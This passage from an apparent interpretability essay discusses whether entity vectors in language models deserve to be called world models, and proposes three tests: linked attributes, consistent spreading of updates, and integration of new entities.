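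If the only evidence is that many readers use the same entity vector, the case against calling it a world model is stronger. The term suggests that the vector's parts are related in the same way as the things they represent, whereas having many readers only describes how the network uses the vector. One vector could hold country, language and currency without any such relationship between them. Locations come closest to deserving the name, because the distances between cities follow from where each city is, without a separate entry for every pair. Even for locations, researchers would have to show that a language model uses the map they can decode to answer questions about distance.

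Three further findings would make the term much more apt:

- **Dependent attributes move together.** Changing a city's country should also change its continent and currency in the vector itself, before the model reads a question. Swaps that isolate one attribute currently point the other way, although their training often penalised exactly this kind of dependence.
- **Updates spread however they arrive.** The consequences should be the same whether the new fact comes from an edit, from training or from the prompt. A text could say that France has adopted the dollar and mention Paris afterwards. If the vector at "Paris" then encoded the dollar, the model would have combined a stored fact with a new one. The way Ronaldo's vector adjusts to the year in a prompt suggests that this is possible, but ripple effects from edits are mostly poor.
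- **New entities fit in.** A model that learns a new city's location from one kind of question should be able to use it in others. In the experiments with invented Atlantic cities, this worked after training on angles but not after training on distances.

A model wouldn't need to meet these conditions for everything it knows. If it met them for cities and countries, it would have a local world model of that part of geography, even if it still looked up each company's CEO separately.
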